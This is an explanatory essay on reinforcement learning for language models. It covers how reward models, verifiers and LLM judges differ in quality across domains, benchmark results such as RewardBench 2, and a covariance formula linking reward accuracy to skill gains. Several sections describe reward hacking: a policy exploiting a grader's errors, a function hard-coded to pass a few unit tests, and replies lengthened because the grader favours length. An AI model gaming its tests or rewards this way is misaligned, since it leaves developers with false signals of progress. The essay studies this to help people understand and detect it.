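# Uneven reward model quality across domains and how it steers what language models get good at

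## Rewards in language model training and what makes one good or bad

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model writes responses to prompts, a grader gives each response a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. How reliable the reward is depends on the task. A short program can check whether a response is right for some tasks, but for others developers can only predict what people would like. Since training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, uneven rewards may explain some of the uneven ability of language models.

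Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, grades such an answer by checking that the function returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. The reward is 1 if all three checks pass and 0 otherwise. Now suppose a patient writes that a mole has changed shape and asks whether to worry. A good reply is medically accurate, conveys the right degree of urgency, and uses words that a frightened person will act on. No program can check for these qualities, so the reward usually comes from a second neural network, trained on people's past choices between pairs of replies, that estimates how much people would like this one.

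The program that runs the Fibonacci function is a *verifier*, which checks a response against tests or a reference answer. Some verifiers are small models instead. Training on a verifier's scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The network that scores the reply to the patient is a *reward model*, and training on its scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Tasks with no test or reference answer, like the patient's, are *open-ended*.

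### From a score to a changed model

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and training changes those probabilities. Each round, the training procedure draws a batch of prompts and samples responses from the policy, often many per prompt. The grader scores them. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a response, an optimiser works out which small change to the model's weights would make that token more likely, and multiplies the change by a measure of how good the response was. The response becomes more likely if this multiplier is positive and less likely if it is negative. The next round samples from the updated policy.

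The multiplier is the *advantage*, which is the reward minus the expected reward on that prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, trains another network, the value model, to predict the expected reward token by token. PPO also limits each update. Once a token has become, say, 20 percent more likely than when the policy produced the batch, PPO stops pushing its probability up. This keeps one odd batch from badly damaging the policy. The value model takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy.

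Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. The policy answers the same question many times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*) and the other answers supply the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the policy makes eight attempts at the Fibonacci function and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. On open-ended prompts, a reward model may give eight decent replies scores that differ only in the second decimal place. GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges those differences to the usual scale whether they reflect quality or noise.

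Training starts from a model that already writes well, and an unrestrained pursuit of reward can spoil it. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drift, so that the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. The penalty is optional: Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set β to zero when they compared RLHF with RLVR.

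### Where the score comes from

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Its training data are pairs: a prompt, a response that an annotator chose, and a response that the annotator rejected. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

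P(annotator prefers A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

With a = 2 and b = 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that such scores are therefore meaningful only within one prompt. A poem that scores 2 is not necessarily better than a diagnosis that scores 1.

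Yin and colleagues used two verifiers, both of which compared the final answer with a reference answer. For competition mathematics, a rule gave 1 if the two were equivalent and 0 if not. For questions from a wider range of subjects, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it could find no final answer. A reward model is given no reference answer, so any knowledge it uses to judge correctness must already be in its weights.

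An *LLM judge* is a general language model instructed to grade a response or pick the better of two. It needs no special training, and Lambert estimates that a judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent, while a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars. But judges make systematic errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* collects research finding that they are overconfident, that their verdicts can change with the order of the options, and that single tokens can fool them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, and model-generated data the reverse. I think the bias is worse for reinforcement learning, because noise partly averages out over many comparisons, while the policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

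A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often written by experts and often specific to one prompt, that narrows what the judge has to decide. The judge marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into a reward. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria can be checked almost mechanically, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others, such as whether the language "stimulates curiosity", leave the judge about as much discretion as it would have without a rubric. Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible on tasks without a single right answer, but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, they make the reward depend strongly on the model that applies them.

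### Two ways for a reward to fail

*Reward quality* is how closely a reward follows the true quality of responses. It can fail in two places, and a reward that succeeds in one may still fail in the other.

A reward can rank ordinary responses wrongly. Annotators may prefer longer answers because they look more helpful, or prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists both among the common errors in preference data, and a reward model trained on such choices learns the errors too. Benchmarks test how accurately reward models rank responses. For example, *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) usually gives a reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones and counts how often the correct one gets the top score, which random guessing would achieve 25 percent of the time.

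Accuracy does not measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. A reward model could rank every response correctly and still score them so close together that the policy hardly changes during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow. It also shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy efficiently and others do not.

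The other failure appears only once training begins. The policy drifts towards responses that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. The result is *reward hacking*, a higher reward without the improvement it was supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treating its scores as the true ones. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models. The true score rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. A KL penalty did not prevent this. In their runs it acted like stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

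A reward model's good accuracy score may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy by the end of training. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that the reward model learns from one distribution of responses while the optimised policy produces another, so good predictions on the first don't guarantee good predictions on the second.

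Verifiers can also be exploited. A function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs and nonsense for all others would pass the Fibonacci tests, but a developer can add more tests that are just as exact. The remedy for judges and rubrics is less exact. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) detects exploitation by having three stronger models from different developers grade the same responses against the same rubrics, and crediting a criterion only when all three agree. A gap between the training reward and the panel's reward reveals exploitation of the weaker grader. This method would miss errors that all three models share and any fault in the rubric itself.

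### Why quality differs from one domain to another

Both failures begin with what people can judge. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model-written replies to mental-health messages, using the same rubric and instructions. Agreement, measured as an intraclass correlation (1 for perfect agreement, around 0 for none), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rating factors, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply does the most damage. Interviews suggested that they disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless: one put safety first, another keeping the person engaged, and another cultural context. A reward model fitted to the average of their ratings learns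 a compromise that none of them holds. With only three raters, the exact figures are not very reliable, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that expert labels settle what a good reply is.

A much larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, seems to show the opposite. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators and report a weighted Cohen's kappa of about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was as high for general prompts as for code. But they collected three to five annotations for each comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart, partly because such a task was probably "overly subjective". This filtering is sensible, but it means that the 0.89 measures agreement only on the comparisons they kept, and that a reward model trained on them learns least about the prompts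 on which people differ.

Checking is also much easier in some domains than in others. A unit test runs in moments, but the effect of a reply to someone in distress may take months to show, and the annotator never sees it. This difference also affects the data used to train learned reward models. For *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model first rated the responses, and people then checked the mathematics and coding answers against known solutions and marked down the wrong ones. They could not always do this for subjective tasks, and some noise remains, according to the paper. Even within mathematics, a final number is easy to check but a proof in ordinary prose is not.

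Reward model quality also depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models, whatever their size, barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues have 8,857 comparisons on code, but only 1.1 percent of these, about 97, concern the language Rust. Comparisons in other languages presumably help with Rust, so the threshold does not apply directly. Still, a large dataset can contain very few comparisons for some domains.

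More data help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain. The gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL distance that the policy may travel from its starting point. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. Once K passes log M, further travel buys no real improvement and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. And because M enters through its logarithm, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the ceiling by only about 41 percent. The law fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons, though a large reward model again stood in for people. In the full version of the formula, M shrinks when comparisons on one prompt have little bearing on another. A domain unlike the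 rest of the data should therefore support less optimisation before the reward stops being a guide.

Finally, a grader can reward only the differences it can recognise. Wang and colleagues required their science annotators to have a relevant degree and their code annotators to have worked in software engineering. The same limit applies when models are the graders. Wang and colleagues note that a dataset annotated by GPT-4 can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, which was right on 86 percent of an older reward model benchmark. A rubric can supply some of the missing knowledge if, for example, an expert writes down that the reply about the mole must advise a prompt examination, but the judge still has to recognise whether the reply does so.

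### The reward that a developer actually uses

The discussion of accuracy so far covers only learned reward models, which are often poor at judging mathematics. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the leading ones did markedly worse on mathematics than on safety. Language models can still get a good reward for mathematics, because developers can compare the final answer with an answer key instead of using a reward model. The *reward source*, meaning whatever supplies the score in a domain, is then a verifier, and its quality is high even if a reward model would have judged the same answers badly.

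No such replacement exists in the case of the patient with the mole. The developer can choose a reward model, a judge, or a judge with a rubric, and that grader's errors directly affect training. A table of reward model accuracy by domain can therefore mislead readers about a policy's *capability profile*, meaning its scores in each domain before and after training. Reward models may be weak in a domain that has an excellent verifier, or look fairly strong in one where the developer has no alternative when the policy starts to exploit them.

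The mismatch can occur within a single task. Wang and colleagues asked their code annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style. Unit tests measure neither, so a policy trained on tests alone gets a dependable reward for code that runs but none for making it readable.

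## RewardBench 2: how accurate reward models are in each domain

RewardBench 2 tests reward models and LLM judges in six domains. It has 1,865 prompts, and about 70 percent of them come from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Five of the six domains use the one-in-four format, where guessing scores 25 percent. Malik and colleagues made the answers differently in each domain:

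- Factuality (475 prompts): Language models answered each prompt, sometimes under instructions to slip in subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each four. Where the two models disagreed, which removed about 30 percent of the items, the researchers dropped the prompt.
- Precise instructions (160): Each prompt includes a constraint that a program can check, such as answering without the letter u. One answer obeys and three do not. The same model wrote all four, which keeps their general quality similar.
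- Mathematics (183): The questions range from school geometry to university calculus and chemistry. The commonest final answer among many samples served as a provisional key, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.
- Safety (450): The prompts ask for things that a model should decline, at least in part. GPT-4o sorted the answers using rubrics for each type of request. One correct refusal competes with three answers that comply.
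- Focus (495): A language model altered each prompt slightly, and answers to the altered prompts became the wrong answers to the original.
- Ties (102): Questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers. A good reward model puts all of them above every wrong answer, and separates right from wrong more widely than it separates the right answers from each other.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. Here are two reward models and one LLM judge from the top of the 2025 results:

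| Domain | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95.8 | 93.3 | 90.9 |
| Focus | 95.4 | 96.2 | 86.7 |
| Ties | 83.2 | 74.1 | 83.4 |
| Factuality | 78.5 | 69.9 | 65.7 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 | 62.8 | 81.1 |
| Precise instructions | 37.2 | 42.5 | 55.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 73.1 | 77.2 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B almost never rates an off-topic answer as good, but its accuracy on precise instructions is only 12 points above chance. Its average score is within a point of Gemini's, but Gemini scores 11 points higher on mathematics and 13 points lower on factuality. The precise-instruction test has only 160 prompts, so scores have a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. Small gaps on that test could be due to chance, but Gemini's 18-point lead over QRM is too large to be.

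Developers don't need a reward model in the domain where reward models are least accurate, because a few lines of code can check without error whether a response contains the letter u.

A reward model's training partly determines which domains it scores well in. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models, including some that differed only in their training data. For these, they started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model at an early stage of its post-training. The best reward model trained on the Tulu preference data, which GPT-4o had labelled, scored 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on focus. The best one trained on the Skywork data, a selection from existing preference datasets, scored 62.9 and 93.7. Training on both gave 73.3 and 88.9. Mathematics scores hardly changed with the data and depended instead on the starting model. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model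 that is good at mathematics, scored 71.6 in that domain, slightly above one built on a Llama model ten times its size.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made naturally than with errors inserted on request. The factuality domain includes both kinds, so reward models probably score somewhat higher on it than they would on a policy's own mistakes.

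### What a high safety score covers

A safety score of 95.8 reflects how well a reward model ranks proper refusals above answers that go along with harmful requests, which is only part of judging sensitive conversations well. Malik and colleagues say the domain tests both correct refusal and correct compliance, but by their description of how they built it, the right answer to each item is the one that does not comply, so a reward model that simply favored refusals would do well. They also left out some types of request on which people disagree about what a model should do, such as subjective questions.

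An older benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), tests for the opposite mistake. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), 284 of RM-Bench's safety prompts are harmful and should be refused, while 157 only sound harmful. One of the 157 is a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right response is to help.

Neither type of item tests whether advice is sound. Suppose one reply urges the patient with the changing mole to have it examined this week, and another suggests waiting until after the summer. Both replies answer a harmless question, so no refusal test can separate them. The factuality domain might catch a false statement about melanoma, but it would be less likely to catch misjudged urgency or wording that the patient will ignore. An excellent safety score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model grades health advice well.

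### From benchmark scores to trained policies

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests of skills including mathematics, code, general knowledge and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select an answer to each question. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 average and the average quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. Scores in the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

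RewardBench 2 deliberately used a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies got more of the 16 answers right, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less and the results were less informative. The 0.87 therefore applies to a policy whose results can improve a lot when the reward model chooses well.

RewardBench 2 predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and measured the average score on nine tasks. The untrained policy scored 54.1. Four of the runs show the pattern:

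| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu SFT, very low benchmark score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Bad reward models harmed the policy or helped it little. But nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7, all from the policy's own lineage and trained on similar prompts, brought the policy's score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Among these nine, the more accurate models produced no visibly better results.

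The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the most surprising results. They had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and made the best choices in best-of-16 sampling, yet they raised the policy only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Loosening the KL penalty did not close the gap. The mismatch between reward model and policy was not very large, since Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. The PPO test left out more distant families, such as Qwen, because their different tokenizers complicate the training code.

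The cause is unclear. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from related models, but such a small preference seems unlikely to undo nearly all of the gain on its own. They recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from one's own policy, rather than simply downloading the top scorer. Unfamiliar prompts also hurt performance, though less. With two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data, the policy scored 57.0 and 58.5.

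In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained a policy on each of nine reward models, let people vote on the results, and checked which benchmark scores predicted the votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The other consists of 2,555 prompts from five existing tests, each with 32 sampled answers marked by the tests' own checks.

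Athene-RM-70B was the best reward model at picking the correct answer from a pair with one correct and one incorrect answer, where guessing scores 50 percent. It scored 79 percent on mathematics, 68 on code, 62 on instruction following and 59 on graduate-level science. Many others did no better than chance on code, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest of the nine models, which scored 49 percent.

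For the training experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt was paired, as the preferred one, with an answer from a randomly drawn rank. A policy was then trained on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method than PPO that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without sampling new answers during training. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and, for comparison, three models without this training.

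The untrained policy had a rating of 1178. Training on Athene-RM-70B raised it to 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55 percent of direct comparisons with the untrained policy. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated between 1172 and 1176, no better than the untrained one. Two of those four reward models came from the Skywork family, which does well on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2 and ArmoRM scores 66.5, but voters rated the policy trained on ArmoRM higher, at 1189 compared with 1173.

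Two differences may explain why the choice of reward model mattered in the DPO experiment but hardly mattered in nine of the PPO runs. First, the nine PPO reward models came from one team, were built from related models and learned from overlapping data, while those in the DPO experiment came from several developers and probably had more varied faults. Second, the DPO experiment measured outcomes by votes, which reflect tone and layout as well as correctness, while most of the nine PPO tasks have definite answers.

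Frick and colleagues computed each reward model's accuracy by category, including mathematics, coding and instruction following, and tried different ways of combining the category scores. Combinations that stressed a reward model's weakest categories predicted the votes better than the average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. This is plausible, but with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95, and the experiment used only one policy and one training method. The votes also rate each policy as a whole, so they can't show that a reward model weak in mathematics produces a policy weak in mathematics. The nine-task averages from PPO can't show this either.

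### The picture in 2026

The leading scores on RewardBench 2 have risen since the original results, in which the best was 77.2. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, and 78.2 for the version built on Qwen3-8B. Not every domain has improved. *BiArbiter* (2026) reports that a new 4-billion-parameter grader scores 95.6 on focus but only 44.4 on precise instructions, well below Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2025 score.

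Improvement in most domains can also hide a large drop in accuracy in one. *VERA* (2026) adapted LLM judges with preference data not focused on safety. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method improved the judges in all five RewardBench 2 domains other than safety. Accuracy on safety fell from 81.4 to 50.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1 to 57.3 percent for the larger one.

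High scores on public benchmarks have attracted suspicion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes its models' strength to carefully selected preference data, but a researcher's blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points to a result that seems too good. On JudgeBench, another public test, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 82 percent, while the best earlier reward model of its type had reached 74 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.9 percent after thousands of tokens of reasoning on each item, whereas the reward model used about as much computation as one token requires.

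Three benchmarks from 2026 use new material. They also measure different skills, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that a reward model had been trained on the older tests.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the style of answer a user wants. Each item has four answers to the same question in different styles, and a prompt that makes one of them the right choice. For example, when the question is what armed robbery means, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a legal definition, and a longer, chatty one suits a workshop for teenagers. The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the right answer 56.1 percent of the time for chat, 53.4 for safety, 45.2 for writing and 42.0 for reasoning. The Llama-based version, which leads RewardBench 2, scored lower in all four domains.

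*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese, divided into five levels. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge, scored 91.8 percent on legal knowledge, 87.5 on decisions such as predicting a sentence, 87.0 on analysis, 82.7 on writing legal documents and 81.4 on understanding them. Most dedicated reward models scored lower than strong general models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.1 overall and the Llama-based version 70.9, although Qwen's stronger Chinese may account for some of that difference.

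Huang and colleagues also gave some of the judges a reference answer. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, rose from 77.8 to 86.1 percent, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7 without a reference. GPT-5.2 rose from 78.9 to 93.9 percent on decisions. Results on writing were mixed, and two of the five judges got worse. A reference helps most when there is one answer to match, but a defence pleading can be good in many ways.

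*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the difference in general quality between preferred and rejected answers. Its 2,830 pairs answer questions about arts, lifestyle and society, and the rejected answer in each pair ignores what the user cares about. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for factuality and relevance. On the user's own criteria, preferred answers averaged more than 4.8 out of 5 and rejected ones less than 1.5. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had an accuracy of 72.4 percent on arts, 75.9 percent on lifestyle and 75.5 percent on society.

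The graders in that test saw the question but no information about the user, so they could succeed only where the user's wishes matched most people's. Adding the user's history to the prompt made them worse, because reward models do not normally train on such histories. When a separate model first turned the history into a short list of criteria, the graders recovered the loss and often did better than they had without the history. Ma and colleagues also trained small policies with PPO on six reward models, and found a rank correlation of 0.37 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. This is higher than for the earlier personalised benchmarks they tried, but with six reward models it could easily be chance.

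### Why the benchmarks disagree about the weak domains

Safety is among the strongest domains on RewardBench 2 and *RM-Bench*, but the best dedicated reward model gets only about half of the safety items right on RMGAP. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, appears in the results of four of the benchmarks, so its scores show what changes when only the test does. Since guessing earns 25 percent on some tests and 50 on others, the table rescales each accuracy:

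rescaled score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

Guessing then scores 0 and perfection 100.

| Domain | RewardBench 2 | *RM-Bench* | Preference Proxy Evaluations | RMGAP (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 91 | 91 | – | 33 |
| Chat (focus on RewardBench 2) | 95 | 39 | – | 34 |
| Mathematics (with code on RMGAP) | 50 | 21 | 40 | 24 |
| Code | – | 9 | 4 | – |
| Following instructions | 23 | – | 22 | – |

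RMGAP reports results for choosing from two answers and from four, and this reward model's rescaled scores are lower with four in every domain. The difference in format therefore can't explain the high scores on RewardBench 2.

Most of the disagreement comes from benchmarks using the same domain names for different tests. RMGAP has no harmful prompts because it requires answers in different styles, and refusals all sound alike. In its safety domain, the reward model must choose which of several acceptable explanations suits the reader, which is much harder than judging whether to refuse. In the chat domain, the wrong answer is off-topic on RewardBench 2, contains a planted factual error on RM-Bench, and has the wrong style for the request on RMGAP.

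Reward models look weak at mathematics on nearly every benchmark, but for different reasons. RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations test whether a reward model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For RMGAP, Zhou and Li removed incorrect answers from the reasoning items and varied only the style, so a low reasoning score there is no evidence that a reward model can't recognise a wrong proof. Zhou and Li think the reasoning items are hard because a derivation or a piece of code leaves little room for style, which makes the four answers look much the same.

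Style and length also affect reward models' scores on tests of correctness. *RM-Bench* includes hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.6 percent on these, worse than chance, against 89.0 percent on the easy ones. Wrong answers also appear to tend to be longer in the code items of Preference Proxy Evaluations, where a baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, evidently built to favour long answers, chose the correct program only 31 percent of the time. A reward model that has learned from annotators to favour length is at a disadvantage on those items.

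Zhou and Li suggest that LLM judges may do badly on writing because the answers are long, averaging 1,454 tokens. One judge that rated answers one at a time scored 41.8 percent on reasoning and 33.0 percent on writing, although guessing between two answers should give 50 percent. These low scores are probably due partly to the scoring method, because the benchmark counts equal ratings as a failure, and Malik and colleagues observed that judges often give several answers the same rating. Length doesn't fully explain the results in law either. Legal writing tasks are hard for the graders and have by far the longest prompts, about 27 times as long as the knowledge questions. But the understanding tasks, which are even harder for the best judge, have prompts only slightly longer than those of the analysis tasks, where it does well.

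How much the scores reveal about the reward models also depends on where the labels came from. A program labeled the responses for precise instructions, so a low score there is almost entirely due to the reward model's errors. The factuality labels depend on GPT-4o and Claude agreeing, and reward models trained on GPT-4o's preferences did better on factuality than those trained on the Skywork data. Some of that advantage could come from matching GPT-4o's opinions rather than the facts, but not all of it, since GPT-4o itself scored only 56.8 on factuality as a judge. Huang and colleagues kept only the legal pairs on which a human checker confirmed the automatic verdict, which makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the close cases that a reward model would meet in training.

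Public votes are noisier still. Athene-RM-70B agreed with individual Chatbot Arena votes 66.6 percent of the time, but people also often disagree with each other. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63 percent between annotators on a well-known dataset of helpful and harmless replies. The two figures come from different data, so the second is not an exact ceiling for the first. Still, a reward model that scores 67 percent on such votes may have little left to learn from them, while one that scores 52 percent on code, where tests settle which answer is right, has almost everything left to learn.

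## How reward accuracy turns into skill: the covariance formula and its tests

In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, nine reward models of quite different accuracy produced policies with almost the same skill. An equation from evolutionary biology helps explain how a more accurate reward model can fail to produce a larger gain in skill. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a language model in training, with responses in place of animals.

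### How one update changes an average

Suppose the policy has four possible replies to the patient with the changing mole, each with probability 0.25. An update changes these probabilities to 0.30, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.20. Each reply's weight is its new probability divided by its old one, which gives 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. If the first and second replies advise an examination, the share of replies that do so rises from 0.50 to 0.575. If the first and third open with sympathy, the share that do so also rises, from 0.50 to 0.525, even if the grader ignored the sympathy.

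The general result takes three steps to derive. Let s be a response's score on some property, w the response's weight, and E[ ] an average over the old policy's responses.

1. The average weight, E[w], is 1, because the new probabilities must add up to 1.
2. The old average of the property is E[s]. The new average is E[w × s], because multiplying by the weight turns each response's old frequency into its new one.
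3. The change is therefore E[w × s] − E[s]. Since E[w] = 1, this equals E[w × s] − E[w] × E[s], which is the definition of a covariance.

So:

change in the average of s = Cov(w, s)

A property becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to gain probability. In the example, the covariance for advising an examination is 0.575 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.075, which matches the change found by counting.

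These steps are exact and hold for any training method. They require a fixed property, meaning that the same response to the same prompt always has the same score. Correctness, length and politeness qualify, but the network's internal activity does not, because training can change the activity that a given text produces. Price's full equation has a second term for such changes.

With many prompts, the total change is the average of the covariances within each prompt, because training moves probability only between responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores every diagnosis above every poem, that difference therefore has no effect on the policy. To improve the policy, the reward model has to score good replies above bad ones to the same question.

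### Code and advice with unequal rewards

True quality, q, can be the property. Getting from weights to rewards takes an assumption about the training method, and a convenient one is that each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(η × r) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the reward and η is the step size. When η is small,

w ≈ 1 + η × (r − average r)

The bracket is the advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Putting this weight into the covariance gives

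gain in average quality ≈ η × ρ × σ_r × σ_q

where ρ is the correlation between reward and quality, and σ_r and σ_q are their spreads (standard deviations), all measured among the policy's current responses to a prompt.

The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Code and advice have the same step size (0.1), reward spread (1) and quality spread (0.5), and differ only in the correlation.

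| | Code | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with quality | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gain in average quality per update | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Share of reward variance unrelated to quality | 19% | 96% |
| Equivalent accuracy on pairs | 86% | 56% |

Quality rises 4.5 times as fast in code. The third row is 1 − ρ². The last row is the chance that the reward ranks two random responses correctly, which is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π if reward and quality follow a joint normal distribution. Real scores fit that assumption only roughly, and right-or-wrong answers don't fit it at all, so the conversion only indicates approximate size. By this formula, the same gain in accuracy raises the correlation most where the reward is least accurate. Going from 50 to 60 percent accuracy raises the correlation from 0 to 0.31, while going from 90 to 100 percent raises it only from 0.95 to 1.

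The 0.9 for code assumes that the reward comes from a good set of tests. In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, the largest learned reward model picked the correct program 49 percent of the time. A reward model with that accuracy would have a correlation of about zero, and training on it would barely improve the policy's ability to write correct code.

The effect of the unrelated variance depends on its source. Random errors don't move the policy in a consistent direction, though they make individual updates less reliable. Errors that correlate with another property, such as length or tone, change that property according to the same formula. In the worst case, all of the unrelated variance in the advice reward comes from length, and length has nothing to do with quality. The correlation between reward and length is then √0.96, or 0.98. Each update lengthens replies by 0.098 standard deviations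 and improves them by only 0.020, so length changes about five times as fast as quality. In the same worst case for code, each update lengthens replies by 0.044 standard deviations and improves them by 0.090.

These figures cover a single update. The next update starts from a changed policy, whose responses may have a different correlation and different spreads. This fits Gao and colleagues' curves, where true reward peaks roughly when the correlation among the policy's current responses passes through zero.

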